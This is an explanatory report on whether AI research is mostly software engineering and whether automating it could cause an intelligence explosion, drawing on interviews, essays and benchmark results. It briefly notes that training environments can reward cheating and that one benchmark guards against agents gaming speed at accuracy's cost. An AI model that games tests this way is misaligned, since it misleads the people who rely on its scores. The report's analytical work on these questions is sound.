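# Is AI research mostly software engineering, and would automating it cause an intelligence explosion?

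## The claim that AI research is software engineering

AI research at the companies that build the largest models aims to make each model more capable than the last. Researchers change how a model learns, gather and clean the data it learns from, run experiments to see which changes help, and write the software for all of this. AI systems now do a large part of the programming. Some observers expect them to do most of the research before long, because they think most of the research is programming. Some also expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because each generation of AI helps build the next one faster.

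*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers interpret the same facts differently. Some see the first stages of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see people using new tools in work that people still direct.

### The intelligence explosion, old and new

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the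 last invention that man need ever make".

Good started from a very strong assumption, a machine that is better than everyone at everything. Such a machine could design other machines whatever that work involves, so he didn't need to ask what it involves. He also passed quickly over whether improvements would keep coming fast enough to produce an explosion, which later writers have argued about at length. Improvements might instead get harder and harder to find.

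The recent version of the argument requires a machine that is good at software, rather than one that surpasses people at everything, on the premise that AI research consists of software work. It also predicts a narrower kind of explosion. A *software-driven intelligence explosion* would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed, so it would not have to wait for new chip factories. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden model this case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

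*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) distinguishes growth that would reach infinity at a finite date from growth that is faster than exponential but always stays finite. Ord finds the first kind harder to get than recent economic models suggest. This report counts both as intelligence explosions, because both keep accelerating.

### Ball's four premises

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gave the software argument a compact form in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Hyperdimensional is his newsletter, and "recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI systems building better AI systems. The think tank FAI, which lists the essay among its own publications, dates it to 5 February 2026. Ball wanted to discuss what automated AI research would lead to, and for that purpose he asked his readers to grant that a substantial amount of it is close.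 Granting this, he wrote, means believing four things:

1. AI research and engineering consist in substance of work such as optimising complex software systems, designing and testing experiments on how to train models, and building the interfaces through which people use them.
2. "A great deal of this work is essentially reducible to the engineering of software."
3. AI models are not geniuses yet, but they are reaching high levels of human competence.
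4. The leaders and staff of the laboratories mean it when they call automated research a near-term goal, and the research staff are telling the truth when they say that AI already writes a large fraction of their code.

Ball calls these propositions reasonable and takes them together to mean that "automated AI research of some form or another will happen soon". He does not try to prove them because, he says, that would take thousands of words on old debates about AI capabilities, which he thinks events have largely settled. This is fair in an essay about consequences, but it means the essay is not evidence for the premises. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, does argue for full automation, partly on the grounds that most of the work is routine.

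The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. Anyone who watched researchers at work for a few months could check the first two, and tests of models bear on the third. The fourth is about whether engineers are sincere. Even if every engineer who reports that AI writes most of the code is telling the truth, it doesn't follow that AI does most of the research unless writing code was most of the research to begin with, which the first two premises were supposed to establish.

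On the day Ball published, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said that early versions had helped to build the final one. Ball's sequel, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, quotes OpenAI as saying that researchers used the model to monitor and debug its own training run, track patterns during training and propose fixes. These are the kinds of tasks on Ball's list, though in OpenAI's description human researchers asked for the help and made use of it.

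### Three claims that sound alike

The sentence "AI research is mostly software engineering" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people switching between these meanings. The division of meanings below is this report's, not Ball's.

- The *weak claim*: most working hours in AI research go to software work.
- The *middle claim*: a good software engineer's skills suffice for nearly all of it.
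- The *strong claim*: a system that automates software engineering thereby automates AI research.

A researcher might spend an hour deciding which experiment to run and the next nine working days writing and debugging the code for it. The weak claim is clearly true of her. The middle claim is also true if any competent engineer would have picked an equally good experiment, but false if her choice drew on years of seeing training runs go wrong, even though choosing took little more than one per cent of her time. In that hour she used *research judgement*, the ability to choose which questions and experiments deserve effort and to tell whether a result means what it seems to mean.

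The strong claim adds an assumption about machines. Besides finishing the tasks they receive, good engineers notice when a specification is wrong, or when the client needs something other than what they asked for. Coding systems do best on *well-specified tasks*, where the goal is fixed in advance and the result is easy to check, often with a program. A system could finish all such tasks and still lack a good part of what an engineer knows. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argues that computers can check code, and that progress on checkable work does not show that models are advancing in the other ways that improving themselves would require. If he is right, the strong claim could be false even if the middle one is true.

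Ball's wording supports the weak claim. Read strictly, "a great deal of this work" does not commit him to "most". "Reducible" is stronger and closer to the middle claim, but it applies only to that part of the work. His list also includes designing experiments. Writing the code for an experiment is software engineering, but deciding which experiment would settle a question is not obviously so. The second premise works only because "a great deal" leaves room for this exception.

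Other parts of Ball's essay count against the strong claim, at least for the models of early 2026. As an illustration, he imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 investigate new paradigms. He says both groups spend a huge amount of their effort on code. But he also says models are still unreliable at carrying out experiments over several days, and "often fall down altogether" at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas. Dividing computing power among rival projects is a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, which he thinks are much harder to automate than coding.

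Ball answers that the models may not need great ideas of their own, because a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test far more ideas than anyone can now. That seems plausible, and it would transform the researcher's job, but the researcher would still be involved. Ball's own conclusion requires little more than the weak claim and competent models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar distinction in April 2026. Its document on the Mythos Preview model reported that AI was speeding up the company's progress, but that the gain was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes the document in a note (Kwa, 2026).

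### What goes into AI progress

The importance of automated coding depends on what else AI research needs. The inputs are labour, computing power ("compute") and data. Labour includes the hours of researchers and engineers and, increasingly, the work of AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides compute by use. *Training compute* goes into the model that the company will deploy. *Research compute* goes into experiments, such as training several small models with and without a new method to see whether the method helps. A third portion runs finished models, including those that assist the researchers.

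Labour and research compute together produce *software progress*, which means getting more capability from the same computing power through better algorithms, data, training methods or code. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) puts software and hardware on one scale, "effective compute". Its growth between two models is how much more compute the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer one, using the algorithms of their own day and with about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold, with one doubling from chips and one from software. A software-driven intelligence explosion would have to come from software doublings alone.

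Coding systems affect the labour input first, so two measures of speed differ. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time. *Acceleration* is the factor by which a laboratory's overall capability progress speeds up. Acceleration is usually much smaller, because a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day must still wait for chips to run it on and for the run to finish.

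Kwa illustrates the gap between researcher uplift and acceleration with a formula from another analyst, Ryan Greenblatt. Acceleration is roughly uplift raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute raised to the power 0.45. If compute stays constant, an uplift of 2.8 gives an acceleration of about 1.8, and a laboratory needs an uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace. The exponents are rough estimates, and different ones would change these figures considerably, but acceleration would still be smaller than uplift for any uplift exponent below one.

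In November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The models' benchmark scores, by contrast, had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the scores cover a year and the staff were judging the newest model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's estimates as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them and partly because a gain for individuals is not an equal gain for the company. Even if the true uplift were 12, Kwa's formula would give an acceleration of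 just under four.

### Two separate questions

The kind of intelligence explosion that the software argument predicts requires both that AI research is software engineering and that faster research compounds. The first condition concerns what the work consists of and who, or what, can do it, while the second concerns what the work yields.

Whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion depends on more than whether that research is software engineering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that machines do all the research and each new generation of AI doubles the amount of research done per month. If each generation also takes three times as much research to produce as the one before, the wait between generations grows by half each time, and progress slows down even though no humans are involved. If each generation takes only one and a half times as much research, the wait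 shrinks by a quarter each time and progress keeps accelerating. The outcomes differ even though the machines are equally good at software in both cases. In general, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, according to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026).

AI research could therefore be mostly software engineering without its automation causing an intelligence explosion. Ball's pessimistic case comes close to this. In Part II, he recalls that new models used to arrive every six to nine months, and that the interval fell to three or four months once companies learned to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Automated research might shorten it again, to one or two months. That would be a large change, but a single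 increase in pace is not an intelligence explosion. His optimistic case is an explosion that reaches superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He considers both cases possible and something in between most likely. His guesses about efficiency gains in Part I are similarly wide, from no new gains to a tenfold increase. All these outcomes start from the same four premises, so the premises cannot determine which one will occur.

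The reverse is also possible, and Good's argument allows for it. AI research might depend on judgement that no coding system has, and the loop might still take off once some other kind of system acquired that judgement. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took a related view in a comment under Part II. The member wrote that today's systems probably speed up AI research and development by less than 50 per cent overall, because they can do some parts of the work but are nowhere near doing all of it. The group still expects an intelligence explosion at around the time of full automation. Progress could also feed on itself outside the laboratory, whether or not AI research is software engineering. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, the output pays for more computing power, and the computing power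 makes AI more capable again.

One connection between the two questions is that any part of the research that still needs people moves at human speed, however fast the rest becomes, and can slow every turn of the loop, not only the first. How much of the work still needs people depends on what researchers at these companies do each day.

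## The work inside an AI laboratory, task by task

AI researchers work in a cycle. They form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it and study the results, and then usually go back a step or two. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, based this description on interviews with eight researchers and engineers. A bug or an odd result during an experiment can start a smaller cycle, in which researchers form and test hypotheses about the cause.

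Epoch AI, the research institute that published Owen's interviews, has since divided the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this scheme to the work the company's researchers give to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Only building clearly consists of writing code, though running and analysing experiments also involve a fair amount.

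The table below divides the work slightly differently, to show how people check each kind of result. The waiting times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How much is writing code | How people check the result | Wait for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising training and inference code | Working code; measurements of where the time goes | The same results in less time or memory | Nearly all | Compare outputs with the old version and time both | Seconds to hours |
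| Preparing data and training environments | Raw text, tasks, grading programs | Material for a model to learn from | Much of it | Automatic filters; then train a model on it and test the model | Minutes for filters, days or weeks for the effect on a model |
| Designing experiments | A hypothesis, earlier results, a compute budget | A plan of what to vary, hold fixed and measure | Little | Criticism from colleagues, then the experiment itself | Days to weeks |
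| Launching and debugging experiments | The plan, code, a cluster of chips | A finished run whose records are sound | Most of it | Error messages; careful comparison where there are none | Minutes for a crash, days or more for a silent fault |
| Reading results | Scores, training records, samples of output | A conclusion and a next step | Some, for analysis and graphs | Follow-up experiments | Days to weeks |
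| Building interfaces and harnesses | A trained model, tools, users' tasks | Software through which the model acts | Nearly all | Run the tasks again; watch users | Hours to days |
| Choosing directions and allocating compute | Results so far, forecasts, a limited stock of chips | Priorities, and a share of compute for each project | Almost none | See whether later models improve | Months or longer |

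Work on kernels, the low-level routines that run on the chips, is the clearest example of work that can be checked quickly. An engineer who rewrites a kernel can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, confirm that the outputs agree, and time both. Clark counts kernel work among the harder tasks in AI development, but he concedes that it suits AI unusually well because the results are so easy to verify. Thinking of a good design can still be hard, even though timing the code is enough to reject a bad one. One of Owen's interviewees had to reverse-engineer the design of the chips before he could write faster code for them, and he was also looking for a general way to express deep-learning operations that would fit the hardware.

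Data work is harder to check. A program can find duplicates in a dataset within minutes, but researchers have to train a model on the dataset to find out whether it improves the model. A training environment is a simulated workspace where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the attempts. Clark points out that cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to pass a test, and training on such a test teaches the model to cheat. This can happen even when the grading program works as written, because the mistake is in what its author chose to reward.

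The share of a researcher's time spent running experiments depends on the experiments' scale. Owen's interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Of those who worked on large ones, one painstakingly tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet, and another dealt mostly with problems that arise in large computing clusters and that research papers never describe.

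The decisions at the bottom of the table include which project gets most of a company's chips, and the company will never see what the rejected project would have produced. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents write. This is weak evidence about how well agents plan, since human planners also write far fewer words than programmers. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

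### One improvement, from idea to main run

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers, though its two main coding tasks come from Owen's interviews.

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to relate the words of a text to one another. In its standard form, the model compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A researcher suspects that some layers of her company's model make little use of distant words. She proposes using "sparse" attention, which skips most of the comparisons, in those layers. She hopes this will make training a few per cent cheaper without making the model worse. Choosing this idea over a dozen others took some knowledge of how models behave and hardly any programming.

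For a small test, she edits the training code and trains two small models on the same data, one with sparse attention and one without. This is software engineering, and there can be a lot of it. Owen showed his interviewees almost the same task and asked what it would mean if AI could do it alone. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, quotes one who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention and thought such an AI would automate 60 per cent of their time. Another estimated it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

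The comparison also has to be fair. If she carefully tunes the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) for the new version but leaves the old version on its old setting, the new one may perform better only because of the tuning. The code runs equally well whether or not the comparison is fair, so an engineer who knows only the code would have no reason to object.

Her small model does as well as the standard one and trains six per cent faster. When she tries a model ten times as large, the sparse version does slightly worse than the standard one. Either the idea fails at larger scale or the code has a bug. One of Owen's interviewees raised the same problem with AI agents. When an agent reports that a method failed, the researcher has to decide whether to give up on the method or suspect the agent's code.

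She suspects the code because the quality drops too suddenly to fit the explanation she would otherwise have believed. After a week she finds that two operations on the chip overlap, so one sometimes reads numbers before the other has finished writing them. Owen's second sample task was a bug of this type. A sceptical interviewee objected that the hard bugs raise no error and merely give wrong results, and that an AI able to find them would be far more useful. Finding and fixing the bug takes software skill, but she also needed a view of what the result should have been to decide to spend a week looking for it.

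With the bug gone, the larger model matches the standard one. It also runs a little slower, since one operation now waits for the other, and the saving shrinks to five per cent. The company must decide whether to include the change in its next main run. The change would save $10 million of the run's $200 million cost, but if it fails late and forces the company to start again, that will cost another $200 million. On these figures the change is worth including only if the chance of such a failure is below about five per cent. Tests on smaller models can't measure that chance directly, so people who have seen large runs go wrong will have to estimate it. They will also have to consider whether the change works with a dozen others that have each passed tests alone. If they approve it, merging the code is ordinary engineering again.

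Most of the time in this story goes to software work. A strong engineer without research experience could have done nearly all of that work, but might have dropped a good idea after the larger test or put a risky one into the main run.

### What surrounding software can do for a fixed model

Interface building, the work of packaging a finished model for its users, can change what the model achieves. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act over many steps. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

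With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other harness preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations instead of letting them overflow. With it, the model scored 99.9 per cent at a lower cost, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 62.7 per cent score came from the maximum setting for how long the model reasons, and the 99.9 per cent score came from a lower one. At the maximum setting, the model scored 98.6 per cent with the second harness, so the harness accounts for almost the whole gap.

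OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect, which the company had found two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did so badly at the games that staff read through its attempts. They noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. Turning on two existing settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. This took little programming. Most of the work was diagnosis, which began when someone thought the low score looked wrong.

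TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7 per cent against 7.8, both on the standard harness. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 with the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored on a second harness. Astra's gain from 62.7 to 99.9 reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time, and better harnesses would not necessarily keep raising scores by as much. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the second harness removed a handicap, which can be done only once. The model also mattered a great deal, since similar settings took Sol only to 38.3 per cent, though on a different set of games.

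The comparison shows that software work can raise a model's measured ability without further training. It does not show whether an AI system could have found the fault in the harness on its own. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which research mostly lacks, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Claims about other models need the same care. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents credits its own harness with raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. Strands ran 25 games, the number in the public set, but the lower score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private, so the two scores may well not be comparable. The harness also let the model write and run its own programs, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, doing part of the interface building itself.

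### What researchers say about their own work

Owen's hour-long interviews date from 2024, when most programmers used AI to complete lines of code and few handed it whole tasks. Four of the eight participants had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects, and the others worked on subjects such as new model designs and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Owen asked what they did all day and which parts AI might take over, then showed them the sparse-attention and debugging tasks.

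All eight participants called engineering and debugging important and time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, but from their descriptions these seem to take little dedicated time. One called the choice of topic "such high leverage", because a poor choice spoils everything that follows. These answers are good evidence for the weak claim, that most working hours go to software, although they rest on people's recollections. Owen recommended measuring the hours as a next step. The answers are much weaker evidence for the middle claim, that a good software engineer's skills suffice, because participants put so much weight on planning and forming hypotheses.

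The participants disagreed about how far automation would go in five years. Two expected agents that could write and run experiments from plain descriptions, and thought these might do half or more of the participants' work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One participant considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The agents that the most optimistic two expected have arrived early, at least in part. OpenAI now says that, by its own measurements, its system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Despite their disagreement, all the participants expected coding and debugging to be automated sooner than forming hypotheses and analysing results.

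One participant doubted that coding and research can be separated so neatly. In truly new work, he said, writing the code yourself makes you see all the decisions in it, and you need to remember them when something goes wrong. If he is right, a researcher who hands over the coding may become worse at judging the work that comes back. His point could also favour automation, because an agent that writes the code is already making many small research decisions and might get better at them with practice.

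For a later, larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each: seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. They asked more about the future than about the working day. They began with how AI would speed up research, what milestones to look for and whether an intelligence explosion was likely, then asked about secrecy, risks and regulation.

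Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, from coding assistants to systems that take on parts of a project and finally to systems that make discoveries. One researcher at a leading company came close to the strong claim that automating software engineering automates the research. He thought that a model "really good at coding is almost already very good at ML R&D", with perhaps a little more work needed. But 15 of the 25 participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them argued that models can already produce ideas in bulk, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad.

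Opinions differed mainly by employer. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements towards automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A doctoral student argued that nobody can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea beforehand, which would make it very difficult to train a model to find one. One professor, however, saw research largely as a vast search through design choices and knew of no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

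Field and colleagues heard several explanations for the division. Company researchers have seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, but companies also attract believers and gain from bold promises. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism and can make talk of an intelligence explosion embarrassing. So neither group is neutral, and counting how many people hold each view won't settle the question. A count is even less useful with this sample, because 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, and Field and colleagues recruited partly among people who had published on self-improving AI. The interviews also predate the models of 2026. They are most valuable for the distinction between ideas and execution, which both optimists and sceptics drew.

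### Does the field advance mainly by routine work?

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI advances mostly through a loop. Researchers scale up some part of a working system, such as the data or the computing power, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale up again. Many other experiments are variations on old ones with different settings, and a machine could choose those settings too. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks it may not need to do so to advance AI research.

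Dean Ball gives a similar picture in Hyperdimensional, citing an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that each laboratory gets about four times as much out of the same computing power each year as it did the year before. Ball attributes this to many small and medium gains in model design, data and tools. If every gain were a five per cent saving, like the one in the illustration, a laboratory would need 27 of them a year. A company that depends on such gains has good reason to want automated engineers.

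Clark names two exceptions, the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which test his case in different ways. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time. The transformer instead relies on attention, which relates all the words in a passage at once during training and so makes far better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Older designs already used attention as an addition to word-by-word processing. The transformer removed that processing, which other researchers were still trying to improve. Repeatedly scaling and repairing the older designs would not obviously have led to this change.

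A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or "experts", and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so the model can grow much larger without a matching rise in computation per word. This exception supports Clark's argument more than he suggests. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, but it became important for large language models only decades later, after engineers had done the routine work of learning to spread the load evenly among the experts and move data quickly between chips.

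Clark's argument is also about how often the field needs a new idea, not how much the idea contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred routine improvements each raise efficiency by two per cent and one new design multiplies it by seven. Then 100 of the 101 advances are routine, but together they multiply efficiency by about 7.2, hardly more than the single design does. The real proportions could favour either side. Clark quotes Edison's saying that genius is one per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, which is likewise about how much effort each part takes, not how much it contributes.

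Even the routine loop may be less routine than it sounds. Seeing what breaks means reading results, which Owen's participants considered among the hardest tasks to automate. One participant also said that much of what AI does well is work people have done before, and gave making things work at extremely large scale as an example of novel work. There may be no earlier fix to copy at a scale nobody has tried.

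Clark accepts much of this. He thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. He expects that systems without original ideas could still improve themselves, but more slowly than systems that had them.

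## How well AI systems do software tasks that can be checked

Clark bases his confidence in automated AI engineering on a series of tests. In each, an AI system does work that resembles part of AI research, and a program scores the result. He concedes that every test has flaws and asks readers to judge the trend across all of them. That trend is steep, and several newer results continue it.

### Faster code and rerun papers

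Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to speed up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The model has to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, and its score is the average speedup over the starting code. Clark reports scores of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 that November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Mythos Preview in April. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

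Speedups multiply, so counting doublings is a fairer way to compare Mythos Preview with a person than saying it is 13 times as good. The models went from about one and a half doublings to 5.7 in less than a year, while a person achieves two in a working day or less. A specialist with a month might get much further.

Clark found no kernel benchmark popular enough to show a trend, so progress on kernels is harder to track. He points instead to individual projects, such as Meta's use of language models to write kernels for its infrastructure. Most kernel tests cover one routine at a time, but *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a complete system for serving a language model with 320 billion parameters to users. The agents had 12 hours and four Nvidia chips. They started from basic code, with no internet access and none of the usual libraries of fast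 kernels.

To score a system, the researchers replayed recorded requests from coding agents and calculated how much money the completed requests would earn per chip-hour. An agent could cheat by making the model faster but less accurate, so the served model also had to keep at least 95 per cent of its original accuracy on a maths test that the agents could not identify in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat SGLang, a mature open-source serving system. It also matched or beat human-built references on the other five tasks, which covered three stages of training, building a harness and managing a cluster. Its overall index was 1.25, compared with an average of 0.60 for the other ten agents.

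These references are existing software and published recipes, not the work of people given the same time limit. The pre-training reference was a recipe designed for far longer runs than 12 hours on four chips, so an expert with 12 hours to adapt it might have beaten it too. Even so, Opus 5.5 built working systems from very little, and they performed as well as systems that large teams had refined over years.

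CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the output. The best system scored about 21.5 per cent on the hardest tasks in September 2024. In December 2025 Opus 4.5 scored 95.5 per cent, and one of CORE-Bench's creators declared the benchmark solved. An agent can pass by reproducing the output even if the experiment was badly designed.

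MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The score is the share of contests in which the agent's entry would have earned a medal against the human entrants. Clark reports that the best system scored 16.9 per cent in October 2024 and 64.4 per cent in February 2026. The February 2026 leader was Gemini 3 in a harness that searches through many candidate solutions.

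### Training small models

*Post-training* turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this alone. Each agent received a small base model, a target benchmark, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. The researchers repeated this for four base models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects from competition maths to medical advice, and compared the results with the developers' own post-trained versions of those models.

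The overall score weights each benchmark by the inverse of the developers' gain on it. Developers gained 83.5 points on function calling (writing correct commands for software tools) but only 27.5 on competition maths, so a point in maths counts about three times as much. The best agent scored 23.2 per cent in the March 2026 paper and 27.9 per cent in a later version of *PostTrainBench*. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports higher scores for newer agents, including one that runs the open model GLM-5.2 in a purpose-built harness.

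| System | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base models with no examples | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Base models with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
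| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer harness | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| The developers' own versions | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

Adding a few examples to the prompt raises the base models' score from 7.5 to 18.1 per cent without any training. Base models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format, which is easy to fix. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily and to find further gains much harder. The newest agents have scored above 30 per cent.

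The comparison with the developers puts the agents at a disadvantage because they get ten chip-hours, while developers use thousands. It also puts the developers at a disadvantage because they want a model that is good at many things, while each agent can specialise in one benchmark. One agent trained a Gemma model to 89 per cent on function calling, against 67 per cent for Google's own version, but nobody tested how this affected the model's other abilities.

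The harness in *TrainExplorer* raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7 to 39.0. It gave the agents a library of more than 300 research papers to plan from. It also made them change one component at a time so that they could tell what had caused an improvement, a basic scientific practice that people had to build into the software. In the ordinary Claude Code harness, the same model rarely switched from its first training strategy.

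*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed two of the main limits of PostTrainBench, the tiny budget and the single target. Four Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight chips, worked for 104 hours to improve one base model, Qwen3-4B, at six kinds of task at once. People gave them starter code and a system that ran their jobs reliably, but no research advice. The agents raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own version. On a second set of questions, which the agents did not know existed, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. These differences are small enough to count as a tie, and the agents' model scored slightly lower than the developer's under the measurement settings used during the run.

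The whole campaign cost about $12,000 and used roughly 3,300 chip-hours. A PostTrainBench run uses ten, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better agents. The agents reached this level by combining known methods and merging one another's models. All four agents chose the same public dataset within an hour, and the alternatives they tried later did worse. They caught problems with the format and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct.

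### METR's time horizon

Each of these tests has its own scale. METR places software tasks on a common scale based on how long a skilled person needs to complete them. It estimates that time for each task, often by timing people, and has each model attempt the tasks repeatedly. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

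The curve gives the odds of success as (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the model's horizon in hours, *t* is the number of hours the task takes a person, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and *k* set to 1 for illustration, the model completes half of the 12-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the 3-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the 48-hour tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on 12-hour tasks. The horizon also measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs, so Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours is misleading.

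According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or a doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend.

For Mythos Preview, METR could report only a lower limit of 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its present tasks. Locating the 50 per cent point requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR has few that are long enough. In a simplified example with five 20-hour tasks and *k* still at 1, a model that solved three would have a horizon of 30 hours and one that solved four would have a horizon of 80, so one lucky attempt could look like months of progress. If a model solved all five, its horizon could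 not be measured.

Clark argues that much of an AI researcher's work divides into pieces that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, and that all of these now fall within the models' time horizon. But METR's tasks come with a goal and a way to score the result. In a research project, someone has to decide what the next piece should be and notice when the last one went wrong. If a project has 20 pieces and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, all 20 will be right in only 36 per cent of projects. The agent can repeat a piece if a test catches the mistake, but an undetected mistake, such as a bug that raises no error, affects everything built on it. Models could therefore have a long time horizon on well-specified tasks and a much shorter one on research.

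### Why automatic checking helps

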